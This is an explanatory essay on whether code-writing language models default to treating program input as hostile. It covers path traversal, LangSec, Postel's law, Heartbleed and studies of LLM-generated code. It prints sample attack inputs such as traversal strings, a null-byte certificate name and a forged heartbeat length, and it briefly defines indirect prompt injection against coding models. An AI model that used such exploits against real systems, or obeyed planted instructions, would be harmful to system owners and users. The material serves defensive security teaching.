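# Can Language Models Learn to Treat Their Inputs as Adversarial by Default?

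## What it means to assume a hostile caller

Language models write a growing share of the world's software, and nearly all software takes in data from outside, such as file names, search terms, uploaded images and requests from other machines. Whoever writes the code must decide whether to treat the sender as a cooperative user who sometimes makes mistakes or as an attacker trying to break in. Human programmers learn, often late, to plan for the attacker. A model usually has to decide without guidance, because people who ask it to write a download page, for example, seldom mention attackers. A model has a hostile-input default if, without being asked, it writes code as though whoever supplies the input may be an attacker.

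### A file download, written twice

Suppose a company keeps reports in a folder, `/srv/reports`, and a web page lets customers fetch one by name. The obvious Python function is two lines long:

```python
def read_report(name):
    return open("/srv/reports/" + name, "rb").read()
```

A customer who asks for `q3.pdf` gets `/srv/reports/q3.pdf`. Then somebody asks for `../../etc/passwd`. On Unix-like systems two dots mean "the folder above", so the joined path climbs out of `reports`, out of `srv`, and down again to `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts. The function returns that file. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since the code joined two strings and opened the result. Security engineers call the attack path traversal. A version written with the attacker in mind looks like this:

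```python
import os
BASE = os.path.realpath("/srv/reports")

def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not path.startswith(BASE + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("invalid file name")
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The call to `realpath` works out where the path leads by following every `..` and every symbolic link (a file that points to another location). If the path leads outside the folder, the function stops with an error. Without the separator added to `BASE`, a neighbouring folder called `/srv/reports-old` would pass the check.

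The hostile string can also arrive by a less obvious route, such as a cookie, which is a small piece of data stored in the visitor's browser. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, gives an example on its page *Path traversal* of a site that reads the name of a page template from a cookie. Visitors can edit their own cookies, so an attacker can fetch the same password file by putting a longer run of dots in the cookie.

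### Threat models, boundaries and checks

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they control and what they want. For the download function, the attacker is anyone who can reach the page, controls every character of `name` and wants files from outside the folder. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same threat model. In each of its 392 tasks, a language model builds the server side of a web application, and the attackers are untrusted users who send malicious requests to the application. One of the applications streams songs from a folder on the server, which is essentially the same task as the report download.

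The trust boundary is the point where data enters the program from a party the program does not control. Which version of the function is right depends on where that boundary lies. If the only caller is a nightly script with a fixed list of names, the two-line version is fine. Often the code alone does not show where the boundary is. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026), models had to judge input checks without knowing whether a variable held raw user input or a trusted identifier. GPT-3.5 Turbo frequently passed inadequate checks as secure, while GPT-4.1 tended to call the unclear cases insecure. Both models are old, but a newer one given the same snippet would also have to guess.

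Validation means checking whether input belongs to the set the program accepts, and rejection means stopping when it does not. Sanitisation means altering the input to make it safe and then continuing, and it has a poor record. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Directory Traversal Attacks* (2025), a course chapter, describes a file-deletion service whose programmers knew about path traversal and deleted every `../` from the path. An attacker can get around this by sending `....//etc/passwd`, because removing the `../` in the middle leaves `../etc/passwd`. The chapter bases this example on a flaw its authors found in real software, and it advises validating input and rejecting what fails.

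Rejecting bad input works only if the code checks for the right thing. In a second real case from the chapter, the code refused any name that contained Java's standard path separator. On Windows that separator is the backslash, but Java on Windows also accepts forward slashes, so the attack went through. Models make similar mistakes. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a security-tuned model whose code checked whether a value bound for a web response header was valid UTF-8, the usual text encoding. That check allows line breaks, which are valid UTF-8 and let an attacker add headers of their own.

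Free text needs a different defence because the program cannot simply reject characters that might act as code. A surname field has to accept the apostrophe in O'Brien, and a comment field has to accept angle brackets. The programmer instead escapes the text for its destination, or passes it to the database separately from the command, so that no character in it can act as code.

### Which flaws count

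MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weakness types, and most studies of model-written code score against it. Besides path traversal, the main input-driven weaknesses are these:

- Injection: input reaches an interpreter, such as a database, a command shell or a browser, which runs part of it as instructions.
- Buffer overflow: the program copies more input into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it.
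- Integer overflow: arithmetic on an input exceeds the largest number the variable can store and wraps round, so that later size calculations go wrong.
- Resource exhaustion: a small crafted input, such as a compressed file that unpacks to an enormous one, uses up memory or time until the service stops.

BaxBench includes an example of injection. Vero and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model, for a web calculator. Its code passed the user's expression to Python's `eval`, which runs any Python expression, including one that executes commands on the server. When the prompt also contained security hints, the same model wrote a small evaluator that accepted only arithmetic.

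Sometimes the person writing the request already assumes a cooperative caller. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) tested five models with prompts meant to elicit flawed C code. One prompt was for a function that copies a message into a 256-byte buffer, "so there is plenty of room to copy the message", which is true only if the sender keeps messages short.

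Other security flaws have nothing to do with hostile input. If a program stores passwords with a weak hash (a scrambling function that a thief can reverse by fast guessing), the harm comes after someone steals the database, and checking incoming data would not have helped. Secrets written into source code and predictable random numbers are also flaws of this kind. Missing access control is an intermediate case, because the caller may well be hostile but the request is well formed, and the program fails to check whether the caller is allowed to make it.

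Many published scores combine different kinds of weakness. BaxBench's 13 weakness types include path traversal and injection, but also poorly protected credentials and faulty authorisation. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) confirmed 75 flaws in 12 generated web programs, of which 48 were misconfigurations and only 4 were injection flaws.

Mixing the two kinds matters because models can be good at one and bad at the other. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared code from nine open-weight models with human answers on the forum Stack Overflow. The models always used a strong password hash. When asked for code to fetch a web address supplied by a user, they often included no check on where the address led. One model's upload code joined the client's file name directly onto the upload folder, under a comment that read "Create a secure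 file path". Rashidi concludes that models do well where the safe choice is a well-known library call, but lose their advantage where someone has to anticipate a threat the prompt never mentioned. The sample is small and the detectors are simple text patterns, but the distinction is sound, so a good overall security score may reveal little about whether a model treats input as hostile by default.

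### Two meanings of "inputs"

A coding model deals with two kinds of input. The first is the data that the program it writes will receive, such as the file name above. The second is the text the model reads while it works, including the user's request, project files, web pages and documentation. An attacker can hide instructions in that text and hope the model follows them, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

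Ji and colleagues treat insecure output and attacks on the model as separate risks. The threat model in *GoodVibe*, a training method for more secure code (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers a developer with a harmless request and explicitly excludes attacks on the model. The two risks are similar in that a stranger's text enters a system that may treat it as commands. But a model could guard every database query it writes and still obey a sentence planted in a project's documentation. Unless otherwise stated, "input" means the data that reaches the finished program.

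### Why training might favour the cooperative caller

Developers usually build a coding model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) across large collections of public text and code. One collection, The Stack, holds six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. Ji and colleagues point out that public repositories contain code with known vulnerabilities and mostly do not enforce secure practice. Thang and colleagues add that the prediction task does not represent security directly, so the model learns only what the code happens to imply about it. Much of the two-line style of code is also correct where it appears, in private scripts and tutorials. The model therefore learns accurately how people usually write a file read, but from code that mostly never received input from an attacker.

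The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. Perhaps few of these requests involve an attacker. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took a tenth of KodCode, a public set of 487,000 programming problems for instruction tuning, and had a language model pick out those whose solutions could plausibly contain a security weakness. It found 1,327, under 3 per cent of the sample, of which 201 involved path traversal. The researchers regard this as good news, since a filter that takes little effort yields usable security examples. It also means that a model learns nothing about hostile input from about 97 per cent of the problems.

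In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a computer runs tests on them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A standard reward for a program *y*, as *SecureCodeRL* (2026) sets it out, is

R_func(*y*) = tests passed / tests total.

Suppose the report download has five tests, four that request existing files and one that requests a missing file and expects an error. Both versions of the function score 5/5, so the reward does not favour the careful one. If one of the existing files is a symbolic link to another folder, the careful version refuses to open it and its score drops to 4/5. The reward therefore needs a separate term for security. *SecureCodeRL* gives this term a weight of 0.4, against 0.6 for the tests, and computes it with a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. In the pilot evaluation the analyser flagged nothing,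 so every model got full marks for security and the term did not distinguish between them.

This account is partly inference, because developers disclose little about their training data. Even if it is right, it does not make the cooperative default inevitable. The same public text includes security manuals and vulnerability reports. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models write secure working code more often than their predecessors, although some of the working code from every model family is still insecure.

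### Five signs of a real habit

Wang and colleagues use "internalise" to mean training a model to write secure code by default, without security instructions in the prompt. This definition is a good start, but a model could meet it by memorising the standard defence for each well-known weakness. A model that assumes its callers are hostile should show this in other ways too. The evidence should count only if the code still works, because a function that refuses every request is safe but has no use.

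1. It appears without a security cue. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, a benchmark of short coding tasks, keep words such as "safe" and "unsafe" out of their prompts, even out of variable names, while making it clear when a value comes from a user. Another way to test for this is to run the same request with and without a security section. Andročec did that for six applications with Claude Opus 4.8 and confirmed 51 flaws without the section and 24 with it. A model with a settled habit would show almost no difference. With one run per version and so many configuration flaws in the count, the experiment illustrates the method better than it measures the habit.

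2. It sits at the trust boundary. The check comes where outside data enters and before anything uses it, so that every route through the program benefits. Patir and colleagues list a check at the wrong boundary among the ways in which a model that knows the rule still produces exploitable code. Checks strewn everywhere are a poor sign too, because they suggest that the model has not worked out which data is foreign.

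3. It rejects bad input and does not repair it. The program has to stop as well as notice: code that logs "invalid name" and then opens the file has validated nothing. This runs against Postel's law, an old and influential piece of engineering advice to be liberal in what one accepts.

4. It transfers to unfamiliar formats and weakness types. Path traversal is in every textbook, so a correct file download could be recall. A parser for an invented file format is better evidence, as is a gain on memory errors after training on injection alone, which Wang and colleagues tested for. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the same weakness carries very different risk from one programming language to another. Some of that comes from the languages themselves, but it is also what one would expect from defences learned case by case.

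5. It survives rewording and long tasks. Calling the caller a "colleague" or a "customer" should not change the code if the page is still open to the internet. And a model that checks the file name in the first part of an application has to do so again in the thirtieth, thousands of lines after anyone last mentioned users. Patir and colleagues found a wider gap between what models know about secure coding and what they produce on whole web applications than on single functions. Many of those applications failed to run at all, so the wider gap reflects trouble with building large programs as well as forgotten defences.

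## Postel's law and the language-theoretic case against permissive parsing

Jon Postel, who edited many of the Internet's early technical specifications, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This rule, known as Postel's law or the robustness principle, seems to discourage rejecting bad input. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) argues that its influence reached far beyond network engineering, because generations of programmers learned from the protocols and servers it had shaped. Language models have presumably learned from the same code. When a model silently repairs a malformed request, it may be reproducing what many good engineers once considered best practice.

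### The advice and its small print

The advice dates from an August 1979 draft of the Internet Protocol (IP), which moves packets of data between machines. In January 1980 Postel published it in two Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that set out Internet standards and proposals. RFC 760 covered IP, and RFC 761 covered the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which turns packets into a reliable stream. The well-known wording comes from RFC 761: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others".

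Postel had honest misunderstandings in mind. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, note that just before giving the advice in RFC 760, he acknowledged that people may interpret the specification differently. A receiver should not refuse a packet merely because the sender's programmer read an unclear paragraph another way. But the receiver had to accept only what it could interpret, overlooking technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". Sassaman and colleagues argue that, read strictly, those words rule out guessing at ambiguous messages.

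By 1989 the specifications mentioned attackers outright. *RFC 1122* (1989), edited by Bob Braden for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's standards, lists requirements for every computer connected to the network. It repeats the advice to be liberal and in the same passage tells programmers to "assume that the network is filled with malevolent entities" whose packets will do the worst possible damage. RFC 1123, a companion document reproduced on Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle* page, gives the same warning for application software.

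Under Postel's law, being liberal means that a program keeps working when a message breaks the rules, not that it trusts its inputs. A server that drops a malformed packet and carries on is robust without trusting the sender. Braden gives a modest example of good tolerance in which a specification defines four error codes and software must not break when it receives a fifth. Sassaman and colleagues explain that this is safe because an error code occupies a field of fixed length, so an unknown value does not change how the program reads the rest of the message.

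Braden also remarked that the Internet's worst problems had come from freak accidents, since "mere human malice would never have taken so devious a course". He still advised programmers to assume malice, because the assumption leads to protective design. This is a decent argument for treating input as hostile by default even in code no attacker will ever reach, because a program that survives the worst packet somebody could design will also survive most harmful packets that arise by accident.

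However, the slogan is much better known than its qualifications, and it leaves out any reference to rejecting input. A programmer who knows only the slogan could reasonably conclude that robustness means accepting input.

### Valid input as a formal language

In 2009, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began developing a theory of why input handling goes wrong so often, which they called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) is the fullest early statement of the theory.

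In computer science, a formal language is a set of strings. All dates of the form `2026-12-05` make up a language, and so do all valid documents in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates every string in the set and no others. A recogniser is code that takes any string and decides whether it belongs to the set.

Every program that takes input contains a recogniser, even if only implicitly, because some combination of checks determines which inputs get through. The rest of the program relies on the result. *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) describes this reliance in terms of preconditions, the things that must be true for a piece of code to work correctly. Checking every precondition on every line is impractical, so the parser has to establish them once. If it accepts a string outside the expected language,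 even code that was proved correct is not guaranteed to work, because the proof assumed a condition that no longer holds.

Some languages are harder to recognise than others. Noam Chomsky arranged them in a hierarchy in 1959, and each level needs a more powerful machine than the one before.

| Class of language | Machine that can recognise it | Example format |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton: a fixed number of states and no other memory | An IP packet header of constant width |
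| Context-free | Pushdown automaton: adds a stack, so it can track nesting | JSON, apart from the rule that keys must be unique |
| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton: has working memory in proportion to the input | A message in which one field gives the length of another |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine: has unlimited memory and may never stop | A document format that can contain arbitrary programs |

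Many programmers check input with regular expressions, patterns that in their basic form have only the power of a finite automaton. These work well for dates and file names but fail for anything that nests. Suppose a checker with *k* states must accept exactly the strings of brackets that balance. There are *k* + 1 strings made of 1 to *k* + 1 opening brackets, so two of them, with *i* and *j* brackets, must leave the checker in the same state. Adding *i* closing brackets to each balances the first string but not the second. The checker gives the same result for both, because it was in the same state before reading the same closing brackets, so it is wrong about one of them. The same argument applies however many states the checker has.

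Researchers have made this mistake too. Several groups built filters against SQL injection (SQL is the language in which programs query databases) that modelled the set of legitimate queries with a finite automaton. One group argued that nesting that such an automaton cannot represent did not occur in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four rules that allow it in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The filters had done well on standard collections of attacks, but they were weak against an attacker who targeted the mismatch between the filter and the database. Treating inputs as hostile by default means assuming that kind of attacker.

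LangSec also warns against handling input with more computational power than its format needs, because an attacker may be able to make the input handler do anything it is capable of. The web calculator from BaxBench, for example, needed only a stack to parse arithmetic with brackets, but its use of `eval` let the caller run any Python code.

Bratus and colleagues offer some rough evidence that simpler formats are safer. In 2015 the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed over 600 entries associated with XML, a more complicated format, and about 60 for JSON. That comparison does not correct for XML's greater age or for how widely people used each format. The history of IP is more persuasive. Packets can carry variable-length options after the fixed header, and bugs in parsing those options crashed or froze firewalls in the 1990s. Many firewalls now treat any packet with options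 as suspicious or drop it, so IP has in practice been reduced to a regular language, although the standard has not changed.

### Where recognition becomes undecidable

At the top of the hierarchy, the task becomes impossible in general. Alan Turing proved that the question of whether a program will eventually stop is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every program and every input. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. If a format lets the sender include a program, checking whether a message is harmless means predicting an arbitrary program's behaviour.

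Some everyday formats have this property. PDF files can contain JavaScript, and TrueType fonts contain small programs that scale the letters. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) describes a 2011 font vulnerability that let one of these programs tamper with the memory of the operating system's core. The paper also discusses Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts are programs in a fully general language. In 2016 a thief exploited recursion in those contracts to drain money from The DAO, an investment fund.

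The LangSec papers do not always distinguish between checking an input's grammar and predicting its behaviour. A browser can easily check that a piece of JavaScript is grammatical, but what the script will do when it runs is undecidable. A recogniser for such a format may therefore exist and still be of little use for security.

Comparing two parsers runs into a similar limit, even for much simpler input languages. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they describe the same set of strings. Such an algorithm does exist for regular languages and for the "deterministic" context-free languages that most parsing tools handle. Momot and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep formats deterministic context-free or simpler, so that they can at least check in principle that two implementations agree.

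Sassaman and colleagues conclude that no "80/20" engineering compromise is possible for undecidable formats. This is true of recognising the full format, but it overstates the practical difficulty. A mail server that rejects every PDF containing a script does not have to predict what the script will do. It will reject some harmless documents, but many organisations would accept that. The LangSec remedy is likewise to choose a smaller language that a simple machine can recognise and to reject everything else.

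### Scattered checks, disagreeing parsers and weird machines

Most input bugs occur because nobody wrote a recogniser as a separate piece of code, and have nothing to do with undecidability. On its page of slogans, the LangSec movement calls the usual alternative a "shotgun parser", in which checks are scattered through the code that acts on the data. Suppose a payroll program reads a file of 500 payments, checking each line and paying it before moving to the next. If line 300 is malformed, the program correctly stops with an error, but it has already made 299 payments from a file it should have refused. A recogniser would have checked the whole file before the program paid anyone.

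Momot and colleagues also count path traversal as shotgun parsing. A 2016 bug in Rails, a popular web framework, arose because a developer forgot to filter dots out of a path. No part of Rails defined what a valid path was, so the operating system determined whether to accept it, without any information about which files the application was meant to expose.

Even a parser written as a single unit can be unreadable. The web server Nginx parses requests with a hand-written automaton of about 2,300 lines, including 57 `switch` statements and 272 cases for single characters. It contained an error in reading lengths that researchers had found in another server, Apache, in 2002. Bratus and colleagues note that finding it in Nginx took over eleven years, and they blame code in which a reader cannot see what input each part expects. They recommend parser combinators, which are libraries for writing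 parsers whose code looks like the grammar.

A parser differential arises when two programs read the same message differently. The best-known example involves certificates, the signed documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website. An attacker who owned `badguy.com` could apply for a certificate in the name `www.paypal.com\0.badguy.com`, where `\0` is a zero byte. The certificate authority's software read the whole name, which ended in a domain the applicant controlled, and signed the certificate. Some browsers followed the C programming language's convention that a zero byte ends a string, so they read the name as `www.paypal.com` and accepted the attacker's site as PayPal. Sassaman and colleagues give this as one of many such disagreements in certificate software. Each reading made sense under the program's own conventions, so testing the authority's software alone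 would not have revealed the problem.

Mobile phones have had the same problem. On Android, the component that checked an app's signature unpacked the app's archive differently from the component that installed it, so attackers could install unsigned files. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 attack on Apple's iOS, which used at least four XML parsers. A malformed comment marker hid text from some parsers but not others, which let an attacker give an app permissions that Apple had never granted.

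The third LangSec concept, the weird machine, explains why bad input so often gives an attacker complete control of a computer instead of just causing a crash. When a program processes input it should have rejected, it enters states its designers never planned for. Its own instructions still run, but in new combinations selected by the attacker's input, so the input acts as a program that runs on the victim's software. Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that an attacker can build any computation out of fragments of the code already in a typical running program.

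Even well-formed input can be dangerous. When Linux loads a program, it adjusts memory addresses according to a table in the program file. Bratus and colleagues cite a demonstration that carefully arranged, well-formed tables can make the loading code perform any computation, even when that code has no bugs. This is the best reason for LangSec's insistence on simple formats, because a recogniser would have accepted all of those tables.

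### Heartbleed

The bug that made input handling front-page news in 2014 was much simpler. OpenSSL is a library that many websites use for Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure web connections. TLS has an optional feature called heartbeat, with which one side can check that the other is still there. It sends a short message and the other side sends back the same content. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, specify four parts for the message:

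- 1 byte for the type, request or response
- 2 bytes that state the length of the payload
- the payload itself, which can be anything
- at least 16 bytes of random padding.

The sender fills in the length field, so an attacker can put any number there up to 65,535. The receiver also has an independent figure, the size of the record that arrived, which the layer below supplies. OpenSSL's code used the sender's number and never compared the two. In simplified form it did this:

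```c
n = claimed_length;
reply = malloc(1 + 2 + n + 16);
memcpy(reply + 3, message + 3, n);
```

The last line copies `n` bytes, starting where the payload starts. Say an attacker sends a one-byte payload with a claimed length of 65,535. The message is only 20 bytes long (1 + 2 + 1 + 16), and 17 of those remain from the start of the payload. The server copies those 17 bytes and the next 65,518 bytes of its memory, which could include other users' passwords, and sends them all back. The attacker can repeat the request as often as they like and get a different part of memory each time.

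BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* records the repair as Google imported it into its own version of the library. Apart from some related size checks, it comes down to one comparison:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > record_length)
    return 0;   /* discard */
```

For the attack, the left side is 65,554 and the right side is 20, so the server drops the message. For an honest heartbeat with a one-byte payload, both sides are 20 and the message goes through. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, an analysis from the US standards agency NIST, traces the whole failure to that missing check. Without it, the server accepted an inconsistent length, which moved a pointer past the end of its object, and the server then copied up to 64 KB of memory that it should not have read.

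In *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), the cryptographer Matthew Green called Heartbleed "a relatively mundane coding error". It affected OpenSSL versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, which many sites had installed because security professionals were urging them to adopt newer versions of TLS. As with the report download, ordinary functional tests would not have revealed the flaw, because the faulty and repaired code handle heartbeats with a correct payload length identically.

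Momot and colleagues class Heartbleed as permissive processing of invalid input, which fairly describes what the code did, but Postel's law is not to blame. Seggelmann and colleagues had required receivers to discard any message whose stated length was too large. The programmer left out that check, and nobody at OpenSSL had chosen to tolerate incorrect lengths. Heartbleed supports the case for a separate recogniser, which would have had to check the stated length against the actual length before any other code used the payload, but it is much weaker evidence that Postel's law causes insecurity.

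### The patch of 2012

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus did not want to abolish Postel's law. They proposed a "patch" to it, in the sense of a small correction to a useful program, and it has three parts:

1. "Be definite about what you accept."
2. Treat valid or expected input as a formal language, recognise it with a machine of matching power, and generate the recogniser from the grammar.
3. Treat computing power in input-handling code as a privilege and reduce it wherever possible.

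Under the patch, a program can still accept a wide range of inputs, as long as someone has specified them in advance. If an important customer's software sends dates in the wrong order, Momot and colleagues would have the developer add that order to the written specification, where reviewers can see it, rather than write code that silently swaps the numbers. They single out PDF and Flash readers as a warning. Those programs repair damaged files so readily that attackers learned to write files that become dangerous only after the repair, and a virus scanner cannot reliably tell a malicious defect from an innocent one.

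Along with the patch, Sassaman and colleagues argue that "trust in data should only be based on recognition, not source authentication". Authentication establishes who sent a message, but not whether it is well formed, and a legitimate sender may have buggy software or have been compromised. The false PayPal certificate carried a genuine signature from a real authority. The same reasoning applies inside a program. Sassaman and colleagues agree with the engineer Eric Allman that developers should check results from cooperating services and even function parameters, although checking everything everywhere has drawbacks.

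Neither authentication nor recognition can replace the other, so the word "only" overstates the case for recognition. A bank that receives a perfectly formed request to close an account still needs to know who sent it.

Few programmers have followed the advice to generate recognisers from a grammar. Ali and colleagues found little adoption by 2021 and no studies of whether ordinary developers can use the tools. This probably affects language models too, because a model trained on public code will have seen far more hand-written checks than generated parsers and is likely to write such checks unless someone trains it otherwise.

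### How tolerance turns faults into requirements

Thomson and Schinazi reach a similar conclusion in RFC 9413, with an argument that would hold even on a network without attackers. They separate three things that people mean by robustness: withstanding defects, whether in the software itself or in other people's; withstanding attacks; and coping with input that the specification did not foresee. They consider the first two necessary, but they object to the third when it means accepting faulty messages or guessing what the sender meant.

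Suppose a program writes a header incorrectly, but existing receivers tolerate the mistake. The program's author never hears about it, and the program spreads. Years later, somebody writes a new receiver that follows the specification and rejects the faulty header. Its users blame the new receiver, since everything else works, so its author makes it tolerate the fault too. The fault is now effectively part of the protocol, and anyone writing a new implementation has to discover and copy it. Thomson and Schinazi call this protocol decay.

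One of their examples comes from TLS. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, which the standard allows. Client developers could not fix the servers, so they arranged their messages to end with something else, and this workaround became a rule for everyone. Decay can therefore start when others accommodate software that wrongly rejects valid input, as well as when software accepts invalid input. This is a reason to base a recogniser on the specification rather than on one programmer's idea of what looks suspicious.

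Thomson and Schinazi think that a protocol tends to settle into one of two states. If most implementations are strict, a faulty new one fails at once and its author fixes it. If most are tolerant, new ones have to be tolerant too. To reach the strict state, they recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which an implementation responds to a violation by stopping with a fatal error and telling the sender what was wrong. This works only if new implementations encounter strict ones often, and a single strict server may lose its users to a more tolerant one. A language model that writes a large share of new servers could shift the balance in either direction, which no individual programmer could do.

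They do leave room for tolerance. It suits the early life of a protocol, when getting something running matters more than precision, and it may be unavoidable with devices that nobody can update. They also allow it for web pages, because people without technical training write HTML by hand. Another exception is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other what routes they offer. Routers often pass on information from third parties without checking it. The original standard required a router to reset the whole connection on receiving an invalid update, even if the neighbour that sent it had only passed on somebody else's mistake. Many implementers ignored this rule, and many routers discarded only the affected route. In 2015 a new standard set precise rules for doing so.

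In that case the engineers ended up with defined rules for tolerance rather than leaving each programmer to improvise. A hostile-input default requires that the response to an irregularity follow a rule, but that response need not be to shut down at the first one. Even so, the Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the guidance applied in every situation.

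### What a perfect recogniser would leave open

Momot and colleagues reviewed all 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016 and estimated that following LangSec principles would have prevented 35 of them, or about 75 per cent. They attributed 13 of these to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The 12 that LangSec would not have prevented mostly involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. The estimate is better read as an indication than as a measurement, because it relies on judgements by LangSec's own advocates about what would have happened in a differently designed library.

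None of the 47 in the survey came from an input language above the deterministic context-free level. Heartbleed fits the same pattern. LangSec classes formats with length fields as context-sensitive, but a two-byte field can hold only 65,536 values, and checking it takes one comparison. The undecidability theorems explain why some formats never become safe. For most of the code that people ask a language model to write, a simpler part of the theory is enough, which is to define valid input, check all of the input before using it, and reject anything invalid.

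A recogniser also can't reject harmful input that its grammar allows. Ali and colleagues reviewed ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020, and in several of them the harmful input was valid. One was a photograph that disabled Android phones when the owner set it as wallpaper. The image file was valid, but one pixel's colours caused an overflow when the phone calculated brightness. The phone rebooted, loaded the wallpaper and rebooted again. The program accepted images it could not handle, and checking them against the official format would not have helped.

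The report download has a different gap, because a valid name can still lead to the wrong file. A regular expression that allows only lower-case letters and digits followed by `.pdf` is a complete recogniser for simple report names, and it rejects `../../etc/passwd`. But if someone has placed a symbolic link named `q3.pdf` in the folder, the expression accepts the name even though the link may point to any file, and only the version with `realpath` will catch that.

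A valid surname such as O'Brien can still break a database query, so the LangSec approach is to recognise the query as well as the name. In 2005, Patterson and a colleague built Dejector, which takes a set of known good queries and cuts the database's grammar down to the rules those queries need. An injected command changes the query's structure, so the smaller grammar no longer generates that query. Sassaman and colleagues admit that Dejector reuses the database's own parser and so depends on one revision of it.

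The theory does not cover questions of permission. Suppose a customer requests invoice 1042, then changes the number and requests 1043, which belongs to someone else. Both requests are valid in the input language, so any correct recogniser accepts them. Similarly, a shop's website may receive two well-formed requests to redeem the same gift card, a fraction of a second apart, and pay out twice. To prevent either problem, the programmer has to think about who is making the request and what they stand to gain, and a model could learn to write excellent parsers without learning to do this.

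## Where input checks belong and what strictness costs

The function that opens a file is often not the one that received the request. In a large web application, the file name may pass through half a dozen functions in between, and any of them could check it. A model that has learned to treat input as hostile could therefore apply this to every function's arguments, even those passed from elsewhere in the same program, or only to data that crosses a trust boundary. Engineers were debating which approach is better long before language models wrote code.

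### The case for checking everywhere

Eric Allman wrote the mail server Sendmail while the standard for sending email was still taking shape. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011), he argues that Postel's law suited a cooperative Internet, but that programmers now have to suspect "even services that you may think you control".

Allman's examples concern data that looks internal. A company can trust its own database only if every program that writes to it checks its input strictly. A firewall does not help if an attacker hijacks a connection passing through it, or if a virus has taken over a machine behind it. Someone with an ordinary account on a server may be able to gain more privileges by setting environment variables, which are named settings that programs read. Allman concludes that checking input can mean checking everything, down to function parameters.

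Most of this list is compatible with checking inputs only at trust boundaries, because it mainly shows that programs have more of those boundaries than programmers assume. The exception is function parameters, which Allman mentions briefly and without an example.

The best reason to check internal inputs is that programmers make mistakes and programs change. A function that only a nightly script calls this year may serve a public web page next year, and whoever connects the two may not read the function's code first. A single check can also fail. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a paper on analysing programs with language models, works through a system with a parser, a verifier and a processor. The verifier covers too little and the processor has no checks, so if the parser lets through an object with injected properties, nothing later in the system catches it. *Armor Within* proposes addressing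 this kind of weakness by putting LangSec filters between a program's modules as well as at its outer edge.

Even so, Allman asks for moderation, with stricter checks when more is at stake. Website certificates usually arrive as text in a 65-character alphabet. A lenient program might skip any other character, but a stray character could be part of an attack, so Allman would probably reject the certificate. However, Allman would let through an email with an unusually long line.

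### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, thinks that adding extra checks "just in case" does damage. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he points out that checks are themselves code, so each one adds something that can go wrong, which seems to call for more checks. The useful part of the program ends up isolated in "oceans of error-checking code".

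Meyer would divide the responsibility instead. Each function has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees in return. Meyer compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 8 kilograms, the courier owes the customer nothing. In software, a broken precondition means a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the function. A condition can go in the precondition or in an `if` statement inside the function, "but never in both".

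Meyer argues that a precondition does not force every caller to repeat the same test, because a caller can sometimes guarantee the condition without testing it. For example, a program that has just added an item to a list can remove one without checking whether the list is empty. When callers do need a test, they often need to handle failure in different ways, which a general-purpose library's author cannot predict. If they would all handle it the same way, the precondition is too demanding and the check belongs inside the function.

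Contracts don't protect against an attacker, who has no reason to honour them. Eiffel Software's tutorial limits contracts to relations between software modules and excludes those between a module and a person or an outside device. For erroneous user input, it recommends ordinary `if` statements. Eiffel developers can also compile a program with contract checking switched off, in which case the preconditions have no effect when it runs. Python's `assert` statement is similar, because running Python with the `-O` option removes it. If a model protects the report folder with `assert path.startswith(BASE)`, an administrator can disable that check by accident.

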